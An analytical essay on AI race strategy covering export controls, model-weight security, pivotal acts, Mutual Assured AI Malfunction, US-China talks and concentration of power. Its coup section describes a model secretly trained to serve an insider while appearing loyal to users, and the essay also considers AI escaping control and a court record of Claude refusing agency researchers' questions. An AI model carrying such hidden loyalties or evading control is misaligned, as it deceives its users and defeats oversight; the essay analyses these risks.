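A rule that bans chips above a certain performance still lets manufacturers sell chips below it. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a chip for desktop computers, is within the limit. In early tests, ByteDance and others have found that many of these chips working together can do the first stage of training for small models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*. Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of them, at an expected price of about $11,000 each.

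Reports differ on how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies will get. Korea JoongAng Daily writes that Nvidia plans to make 6 million within one to two years. Stockton, in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, expects only 700,000 to reach China by the end of 2027. Beijing may also refuse to let companies buy the chips in bulk.

Chinese chips are another substitute. In June 2025, the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, but Chinese chips remain scarce because the United States and its allies also restrict the advanced equipment that manufacturers need. Alibaba said in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on chips it had designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly working with Huawei on its next model. If these models come close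 to the frontier, they will show that a Chinese developer can train a leading model without Nvidia chips.

### What chip controls cost the United States

Chipmakers bear most of the direct cost. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market, and China provided 13 percent of its revenue. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion that year. The investment bank Jefferies predicted the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

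Nvidia expected the controls to have no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for more chips than it could make. While chips are this scarce, the controls mostly change who gets them, which benefits American AI developers. The cost in lost sales will rise if supply catches up with demand.

China can also retaliate by withholding materials. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that month if the two sides could not settle their dispute over the new rule. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, so a long embargo could slow the leader's own supply of chips.

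### Whether controls keep the best models out of China

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2025 that AI systems better than people at almost everything would need millions of chips. He said well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many, and only the United States and its allies would then have the most advanced models, at least for a time. He thought this lead might become lasting if AI helped to build better AI.

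The smuggling cases support Amodei on one point, since tens of thousands of chips are much easier to hide than millions. But American companies could legally rent large numbers of chips to Chinese customers until November 2026, and Nvidia may sell them millions of desktop chips. The controls of the past few years were therefore a weak version of the policy he proposed. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months during this period, but we can't infer from that how far they would have trailed under stricter controls or none.

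Opponents argue that controls push China to replace American chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, this concern helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales. Officials hoped to slow China's drive for independence while keeping newer chips out of reach. Nvidia has made a similar case, and warned in February 2026 that Chinese chipmakers could eventually disrupt the structure of the global AI industry. (Nvidia profits from sales to China, just as Anthropic profits from weaker Chinese competitors.)

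When Washington offered H200s, Beijing limited imports and told companies to run their models on Chinese processors. This counts against the plan to slow Chinese chipmaking by selling China American chips. China's government evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not American chips are available. The earlier bans probably strengthened that wish by showing how easily Washington could cut off supplies, but lifting them does not remove the fear of new ones.

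Opponents also argue that controls matter less as algorithms improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models rivaled leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware, so it still needed a great many chips despite its efficiency.

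Better algorithms also help the side with more chips. Export controls can only delay a rival from reaching a fixed threshold of dangerous ability, but having a tenth of the leader's compute can remain a disadvantage wherever relative strength matters. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest if the leader gains something lasting during the delay. Otherwise, the controls only delay the same Chinese systems by some months.

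### Protecting model weights

A chip shortage will not delay a rival that steals a finished model and has enough hardware to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimates which of them different attackers could manage, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. This description comes from a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

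They also defined five levels of security. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, describes three of them. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can withstand criminal organizations and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 has some hope of stopping a capable state that has made the theft a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for level 5, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

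Weights are large files in known places, which gives the defender one advantage. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the developer allows only ten gigabytes a day to leave the servers that hold it. A thief would need 200 days to copy the whole model over the network, and by then a newer one would probably have replaced it. But each data center that serves customers needs a copy of the weights, so a company that rents capacity from several cloud providers has more sites to guard and depends on other companies' staff.

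Export law offers little protection against theft, because a license requirement would not stop a spy. An American rule of January 2025 put the weights of advanced models under export control, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Aschenbrenner claimed in Situational Awareness that security at American laboratories was so weak in 2024 that China could infiltrate them with little effort. He expected it to steal the main algorithms, or the weights themselves, unless the companies improved quickly. The known cases show that information does get out:

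- In 2023, people outside Meta circulated the weights of its first Llama model within about a week after the company began to share them with selected researchers.
- In the same year, an intruder gained access to an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details about its technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.
- In January 2026, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China.

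None of these cases involved a state stealing a closed frontier model. They are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen, because a skilled spy agency would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed a theft might not disclose it.

### Secrecy about methods

Methods are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas, including the transformer's central mechanism, are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. They identify 44 ways methods can leak. The 20 experts they consulted thought human sources were a serious danger however capable the attacker, since employees may accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party.

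A thief can use stolen weights to run one model immediately, but it can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains from then on. It needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method this way, so chip controls and secrecy reinforce each other.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how far secrecy sets a rival back. If the leader withholds one year of progress in algorithms, a threefold gain, from a rival that otherwise grows fifteenfold a year, the rival falls about five months further behind. Aschenbrenner expected America's advantage in algorithms to be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger within a few years. At tenfold growth a year, that would be a lead of one to two years. Both estimates assume that rivals do not discover the methods independently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give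 an advantage for only weeks.

Their report sets out five levels of security for methods. The first two are good ordinary practice. At the third, the company would also run programs against disloyal employees and divide its network into separate parts. At the top two levels, researchers would work in isolated, shielded buildings, each would know only part of the whole, and the company would restrict their travel and conversations. Some of this may be impossible without the government's help.

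Such measures can set the leader back more than they help. Suppose strict secrecy adds five months to a rival's lag once, but slows the leader's own research by 20 percent for as long as it lasts. The leader loses one month of progress in every five, so after 25 months the five-month gain is gone. Secrecy helps only if it keeps withholding new discoveries from the rival or if the leader needs the extra lead only briefly.

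### Keeping people

A developer that guards its files may still lose its know-how when researchers who know its methods leave. It can pay researchers more, make them promise not to work for a competitor for some time, or avoid hiring people whom a foreign government might pressure. Governments can refuse visas to foreign researchers or stop their own from moving abroad.

Making researchers wait before they join a rival protects only knowledge that goes out of date quickly. A six-month wait makes a recent training trick nearly worthless but hardly affects a researcher's skill or judgment. Companies in California have even less control over departing researchers, because state law voids most noncompete agreements.

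Strict vetting also shrinks the pool of recruits. A leader that excluded foreign researchers would lose some of its best people, perhaps to the countries it was trying to hold back. A foreign competitor can also open an office near the leader and hire there, unless the leader's government forbids it.

### Rivals in the same country

Most of these measures protect American developers as a group, not the leading one in particular. Chip controls don't slow OpenAI or Google when Anthropic leads, and may help them, because Nvidia can sell its other customers the chips it cannot sell in China. Even if the controls added a year to China's lag, the leading American companies would still be only weeks apart.

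Security and secrecy also work against domestic competitors, but those competitors need less from the leader. They already have the chips and similar programs of their own, and they can hire the leader's staff without anyone having to move abroad. To get far ahead by denying them resources, the leader would also have to keep chips from them, for example by buying most of the supply. Chipmakers and antitrust authorities would have reason to resist that.

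## Stopping rival projects by sabotage, force or agreement

Withholding chips and know-how delays rivals but does not stop them. A leader that wanted to stop anyone else from building a comparable system would have to disable rival projects, threaten their owners, or accept an agreement that also limits its own work.

### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that building a safe and very capable AI won't by itself make the world safe, because others will soon build unsafe ones. He guesses that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. An agreement among the powerful actors not to build dangerous AI would only delay the problem, since chips and algorithms keep improving and weaker actors can follow. He concludes that the first developer must use its AI for a "pivotal act", a very large action that prevents anyone else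 from building an unsafe system. His example is to "burn all GPUs". He doesn't recommend this, and chose it because it slightly overstates the power such an act would need.

Yudkowsky thinks no mild pivotal act exists. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop a determined rival, and that if a mild measure were enough, people could take it today without AI. The second argument assumes that people would already have done whatever they could, but governments could close most large data centers with ordinary legal orders and have chosen not to. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he doubts that even closing them would be enough, saying that a handful of major governments could not keep somebody else from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) within three months to two years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over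 it. His case for a pivotal act therefore depends on pessimism about governments as well as on claims about AI.

To succeed, a pivotal act would have to meet four conditions:

1. It reaches every project. If a search has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each hidden project, it has a 60 percent chance of finding all of them when there are ten, and less than a 1 percent chance when there are 100.
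2. It finishes before a rival does. Recent top models have held first place for a median of seven weeks, which leaves little time to test an action that nobody has tried before.
3. The developer survives the response. Destroying chips in another country would be an attack on that country, and the developer's own government might seize the project to avoid a war.
4. Somebody repeats the act or keeps watch afterward. Suppose a dangerous system costs $100 billion to train at the time of the act. If hardware and algorithms improve at the rates Gundlach and colleagues use, the cost falls to about $110 million after five years and $120,000 after ten.

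The cost would fall more slowly if the act destroyed most chips or ended open research. Still, anyone who wanted the ban to last would eventually have to watch small companies and university laboratories worldwide. An organization able to do that would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to planning a pivotal act even if nobody ever carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he argues that a company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to invade other companies' property. Outsiders would distrust it, and as it grew, its staff would distrust one another. Once it had a powerful system, it would be under pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves. Competitors would hear of the plan from departing employees, fear for their own safety and take more risks to build such a system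 first, which could shorten the lead the plan depends on.

Critch agrees that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI, but he says it doesn't follow that the first developer has to stop them itself. He argues that long before the developer has AGI, it will probably have surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. Critch would like humanity to be able to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan or build that capability.

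Some readers replied that people who favor pivotal acts know about regulation but expect it to fail. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Events in 2026 partly support both sides. After weeks of public calls for stricter rules, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has agreed to limit its AI developers.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggested dividing the work among many states and companies. For example, some could design devices that shut down hardware running a rogue AI, and others could install them in their own territory. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Other readers pointed out that a program complex enough to recognize a rogue AI could probably be hacked, and that a false alarm might lead to an attack on China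 or Russia. Sharing the work could lead to fewer refusals, because a country that helped design the system would have less reason to fear it, but force would still be needed against those who refused.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state can sabotage a rival's AI without having the best AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states that are behind to sabotage any leader that tries to dominate them. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.) They argue that a state that builds a superintelligence will have the others at its mercy if it keeps control, and will put everyone in danger if it doesn't. Its rivals have reason to stop the project either way, and a state that understands this will not start one.

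They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The possible responses they list escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities or threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

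Protecting a data center from attack would be difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They cite as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer program that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Stuxnet is better evidence that sabotage can delay a project than that it can end one, because Iran replaced the roughly 1,000 centrifuges it lost and went on enriching uranium.

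Whether the threat deters a leader depends on the same three values as its decision to attack a rival: victory (V), not trying (N) and failure (F), which here means being sabotaged. It holds back if the chance of successful sabotage is above

(V − N) / (V − F)

If V is 100, N is 60 and F is 40, the chance of sabotage has to be above 67 percent to deter the leader. If sabotage does little more than delay the leader, so that F is 55, the chance has to be above 89 percent. MAIM works better on a leader that already has doubts about its project. If F is 40 again but the leader lowers V to 70 because it fears losing control of its own system, the chance only has to be above 33 percent.

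### Whether sabotage would deter a leader

Critics of MAIM, including researchers at RAND, doubt that rivals would know when to act. Satellite images can show a data center but not what it computes, and a breakthrough in algorithms doesn't require a new building. Even the developer might not realize at first that its AI had begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a project's code and report only whether it complies, though they call this idea speculative. Their answer is more convincing for today's companies than for a secret military project.

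Another objection is that a developer can spread its computing over many sites. As with export controls, losing half of its chips would delay it by about four months at tenfold yearly growth, and losing 90 percent would delay it by a year. The delay is even shorter if the developer has already finished the model and stored copies elsewhere. Attackers could instead interfere with the training, or threaten other things the state values, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But threats against other targets make a wider war more likely.

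Several American developers are only weeks apart, so if China disabled the leading one, another would take its place almost at once. China would have to disable all of them at about the same time, which would look much more like an attack on the United States than sabotaging one company would. Merging the American projects would give China a single target.

It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tolerate ordinary AI services and act only against "destabilizing" projects, especially those in which AI does all the research. But developers are automating their research gradually, and often use the same models for research that they sell to customers. If the limit is vague, a developer may cross it without realizing it, or a nervous rival may attack too early. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should agree in advance on the ladder of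 responses and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the risk of escalation by building data centers far from cities, improving cyberattacks so that nobody has to use missiles, and keeping chips away from reckless governments. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so a victim may not recognize sabotage, which they count as an advantage. But sabotage cannot deter a victim that does not notice it. A state that expects hidden attacks may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate.

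The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate against an attack that everyone will notice. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a forecast of what a rival's research will produce. Even Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as a way to gain time for states to agree on inspections.

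### A race that defeats its own aim

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion after accepting the view of advocates of an American race that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that states are rational and well informed. China and Russia would then see the danger too, and would have reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. They might prefer a limited attack, with its risk of war, to permanent inferiority.

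Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rivals may not understand what is at stake, the project may stay secret, or the rivals may think they can win. The first contradicts the argument for racing, and the second is unlikely for a project of the necessary size. The third best fits the present situation, because Chinese developers are only about seven months behind and still investing heavily. Their confidence makes an attack less likely, but it also means the United States may lose the race.

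A state that avoids war still has to keep control of a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower, and then keep the people who command that system from dominating their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the others to. The illustrative numbers below give the value of each outcome to one state.

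| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 100 | 0 |
| This state races | 80 | 40 |

With these values, a state should hold back if it is more than 67 percent confident that the other will. If inspections would reveal cheating early enough for the state to respond, its worst outcome rises from 0 to 30, and it needs only 33 percent confidence. Verification can therefore work even if some distrust remains.

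Advocates of a race who think the United States could win and stay in control might value victory over a rival that holds back at 120 rather than 80. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even with early warning. Mutual restraint, valued at 100, would be stable only if a penalty, such as a credible threat of sabotage, brought the 120 below 100. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation therefore depends on how dangerous victory would be to the winner.

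### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only nuclear power, and some influential people wanted to keep it that way by force. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country could threaten it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues describe his proposal more strongly, as a call for preventive nuclear strikes.

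The American government never adopted such a policy, partly because its monopoly gave it less power than people imagined. It had only about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself bring surrender or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

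American officials also doubted that the public or the allies would support an unprovoked attack, and President Truman said in 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

The United States also misjudged how much time it had. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The first Soviet test took place eight weeks later, and the Americans learned of it only afterward, from radioactive dust in the air. A government that relied on this estimate to delay a strike until the last safe moment would have waited too long.

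Officially, the United States proposed an agreement. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. It would inspect all countries and punish violators, and no state could veto a punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. It also refused to give up its veto or admit inspectors on the scale the plan required. Ten countries voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without Soviet support.

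The order of steps in the Baruch Plan was a serious problem in itself, in addition to the two sides' other reasons for distrust. The Soviet Union would have stopped its bomb program while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. If the plan had later collapsed, the Americans would have known how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. The Soviet Union therefore had good reason to finish its program before agreeing to stop.

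The United States considered force again in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear bomb, but it did not attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Neither case proves that a leader with superintelligence would show the same restraint, because AI differs from the early bomb in ways that make blocking rivals more likely. As Bostrom argued, a superintelligence might disarm a rival without killing anyone, which would give the leader less reason to hold back. It might also find projects that human spies would miss.

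Other differences make stopping rivals harder today. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate against an American attack, but China and Russia do now. The United States also had one atomic project under government command, whereas several private companies now lead in AI and sell their products around the world.

Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might also choose its own targets. If states believe that it could escape its builders' control, even the leading state has a reason to want limits, and a stronger one than the United States had in 1946.

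### Limits that bind the leader too

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and nobody could check whether others complied. In late 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to address the problem of checking compliance with a draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips to enforce the limits. Others have proposed replacing the national projects with a single international one.

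Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. Past agreements worked best when inspectors could tell the banned activity from civilian activities and when it was not integrated into the economy, and they think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. A secret government project might meet them, but the commercial developers closest to the frontier do not, because they train new models with much the same chips, staff and methods that they use to serve customers.

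The limits would also have to become stricter every year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^25 operations, about half the number used to train GPT-4. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold capability constant. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in about five days. Inspectors would start with a few giant data centers and later have to watch thousands of small ones. Limits on publishing new algorithms would slow the efficiency gains, but research is even harder to inspect than hardware.

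A fixed limit would also let followers catch up with the leader. If the best American models are at the limit and Chinese ones are seven months behind, the Chinese models may reach it about seven months later. The Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union behind, so a common limit on AI should be more attractive to China than the plan was to the Soviets. It should also be harder to get Washington to accept.

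### The US-China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments began with much smaller steps, agreeing in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

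Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) repeats, Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

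TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so a state could comply fully while racing to build a superintelligence.

Both sides are still competing. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the summit. VOA reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That makes an international inspection agency unlikely while he is president.

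The incident channel could still be useful. If a data center failed for ordinary reasons, its owner's government could ask whether the other side was responsible before retaliating, and a government that lost control of an AI could warn the other. Agreeing on limits may take longer than setting up talks. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms nine years later, in 1972. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a delay that long would be far too long. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

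### Cost and the number of actors needed

The table ranks ways of stopping rival projects from lowest to highest by their combined expense, risk of war and risk of accidents. The order is a rough judgment, especially in the middle.

| Means | Who has to take part | Main cost | Likely effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident alerts | Two governments | Very little | Fewer misunderstandings, no delay |
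| Covert sabotage | One state | Retaliation if the victim finds out | Months of delay |
| Verified limits | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries at first, nearly everyone later | Delayed benefits of AI, intrusive inspections, loss of the lead | Years of delay, if states comply |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | At least two states, without a treaty | Repeated crises | Uncertain |
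| Open attacks on data centers | One state | Probably war, possibly nuclear | Up to about a year of delay |
| Pivotal act | One developer | Global catastrophe if the AI or the plan fails | Lasting only with permanent surveillance |

Export controls would come just below talks, since they need only the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

The methods a state or developer can use alone either delay rivals only briefly or carry extreme risks. Verified limits could delay them longer at lower risk, but they need the most cooperation. For now, a few countries could enforce them because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips that very few companies can make. As training becomes cheaper, more governments will have to take part, and each will have to inspect more sites. A treaty will therefore be easier to enforce if states agree to it while frontier training still requires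 giant data centers, but at that stage they may not have enough evidence of danger to want one.

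## How the number of projects affects the concentration of power

Blocking or merging rival projects also removes the organizations best placed to resist the one that remains. Power is concentrated when a few people or systems can act without anyone able to check them, so a merger could concentrate power even if it made AI safer in other ways.

### Why a merger would concentrate power

Forethought considered what would happen if the frontier AI projects in Western countries merged into one, which it calls centralization. The merged project would have the chips, staff and money of all its predecessors. If four equal developers merged, the new project would have four times the computing power that each had before, and no Western rival.

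If developers merged into a single project, fewer outsiders could expose abuse. Rival developers employ people who can judge whether a model behaves as its maker claims, and a rival may win customers by showing that it doesn't. After a merger, this work would fall mostly to academics and government testers, who would depend on the project for access to its models. Chinese developers would still have the skill and the motive, but many Western officials would distrust their findings. Competition also gives a developer a reason to convince customers that its AI serves them rather than its maker.

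The rest of society would probably get less use out of AI if there were only one project. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing sales to a rival. This would matter more as AI improved, because people without the best systems would have less and less power compared with those who ran them.

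A single project would probably also have closer ties to the government, because the president and senior officials have time to work closely with only a few companies. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

How much a merger concentrates power depends on how many projects would survive without it. If revenue can support only two developers, merging them concentrates power less than merging five would. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only four or five of the largest technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, so power was already heavily concentrated.

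Forethought worries that fewer people would then have a say in the future, which would be unfair and make humanity less likely to explore many different ways of living. It also worries that, in the extreme case, a small group could seize permanent control.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running, so a plot can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to do the work of these soldiers and officials would remove that protection. They describe three routes to a coup, and a second AI project would protect against some of them more than others.

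A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him rather than to the law. A second project does little to prevent this if he commands both projects' systems. A second project would help more if different parts of the state bought from different developers and the systems refused illegal orders, but most of the protection would then come from the refusals.

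**Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users, and then sell it to the army. A second project helps most here, because its experts could look for the hidden loyalty. If three outside groups examined the model and each had an independent 30 percent chance of finding the loyalty, there would be a 66 percent chance that at least one would find it. They would have no chance if the developer refused them access. An army could also buy from several developers, so that one corrupt supplier would control only part of its systems. Partial control may still be enough for a coup, since Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

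A few people at the leading project, or in the government, could keep exclusive access to the best system and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. A close competitor would end their monopoly, as long as it was free to help their opponents.

More projects also mean more people who might try. Suppose there are n projects, the leaders of each have a chance p of attempting a coup, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. If the projects are independent, then

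chance of at least one successful coup = 1 − (1 − p·s)^n

The figures below assume that p is 10 percent and serve only as illustrations.

| Projects | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 2.5% |

Going from one project to two lowers the total risk only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success by about half or more. Five projects that cannot interfere with one another are more dangerous than one. The case for several projects therefore depends on whether each can stop the others or help someone else stop them.

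### When the count misleads

The number of projects alone is a poor guide to how concentrated power will be. The table compares four cases by who else has comparable AI and who could stop an abuse of power.

| Case | Who else has a comparable system | Who could stop an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms that depend on one government | Customers of all four | Each firm can refuse, but the government can turn to another |
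| Five firms, one far ahead | Nobody, until a follower catches up | The leader's own staff and public authorities |
| One project under strong checks | Licensed companies, if the rules require it | Courts, legislators or allies, while their vetoes hold |
| Many projects built on one model | Very many users | The original developer, unless it is the abuser |

With five firms, a follower can protect the public from the leader if it catches up before the leader can use its advantage. If the leader is seven weeks ahead and its plot to seize power would take a year, perhaps because the army must first adopt its AI, a follower has ample time to catch up. If the leader is a year ahead and the plot would take three months, the other four firms offer no protection. Even a follower that caught up in time would have to work with others, because a company cannot lawfully defend a country on its own.

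A single project may contain several centers of power. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party to an agreement had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which would give each party a veto. But the parties could not veto how the project used a model it had already trained, unless the chips also required approval to run it.

Forethought suggests further limits on a single project. The project could do only the initial training and safety tests, while private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. Rules could also restrict how it makes money and bar it from paying for advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them, and because they depend on policy rather than competitive pressure. This objection is fair,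 but competition also depends partly on policy, since a government that controls the supply of chips can shut down a competitor as well as abolish a rule.

When many companies build on one model, access is broad, but a hidden loyalty in the original may pass to every version, and the companies may lack the skill or information to find it. The original developer could also withdraw the model from all of them at once, unless they had their own copies of the weights.

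### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Several developers that depend on one government may give its leader more freedom than a single developer would. Suppose a president wants AI for a purpose that each developer has a 50 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. His chance of finding a willing supplier is 50 percent with one developer and 94 percent with four.

A dispute in 2026 came close to this case. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the Defense Department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to bar the department from using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons, because it did not consider AI reliable enough, and for mass surveillance of Americans, because it regarded this as a violation of their rights.

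On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon keep the company's products out of military contracts. By May 1, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. These agreements made Anthropic easier to replace, though they do not prove that the eight companies accepted the uses Anthropic had refused.

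Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. Harris and Cho report that some contractors became wary of the company but that public use of Claude surged. A developer that sold only to the government would have found it much harder to refuse. The government also depended on Anthropic. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran when the Pentagon imposed the designation.

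The courts gave Anthropic only partial protection. Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August, a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the other law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and said that courts should resolve doubts about the law in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The decision could stand even if Anthropic had no bad intentions. The government's evidence included a case in which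 Claude refused to answer questions from an agency's researchers, and a warning from Anthropic that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the vote was two to one, and that the court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The concern is reasonable because a developer with a secret plan could change its model this way. But it applies to nearly every AI supplier, so a government could use it against any company that displeased it. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

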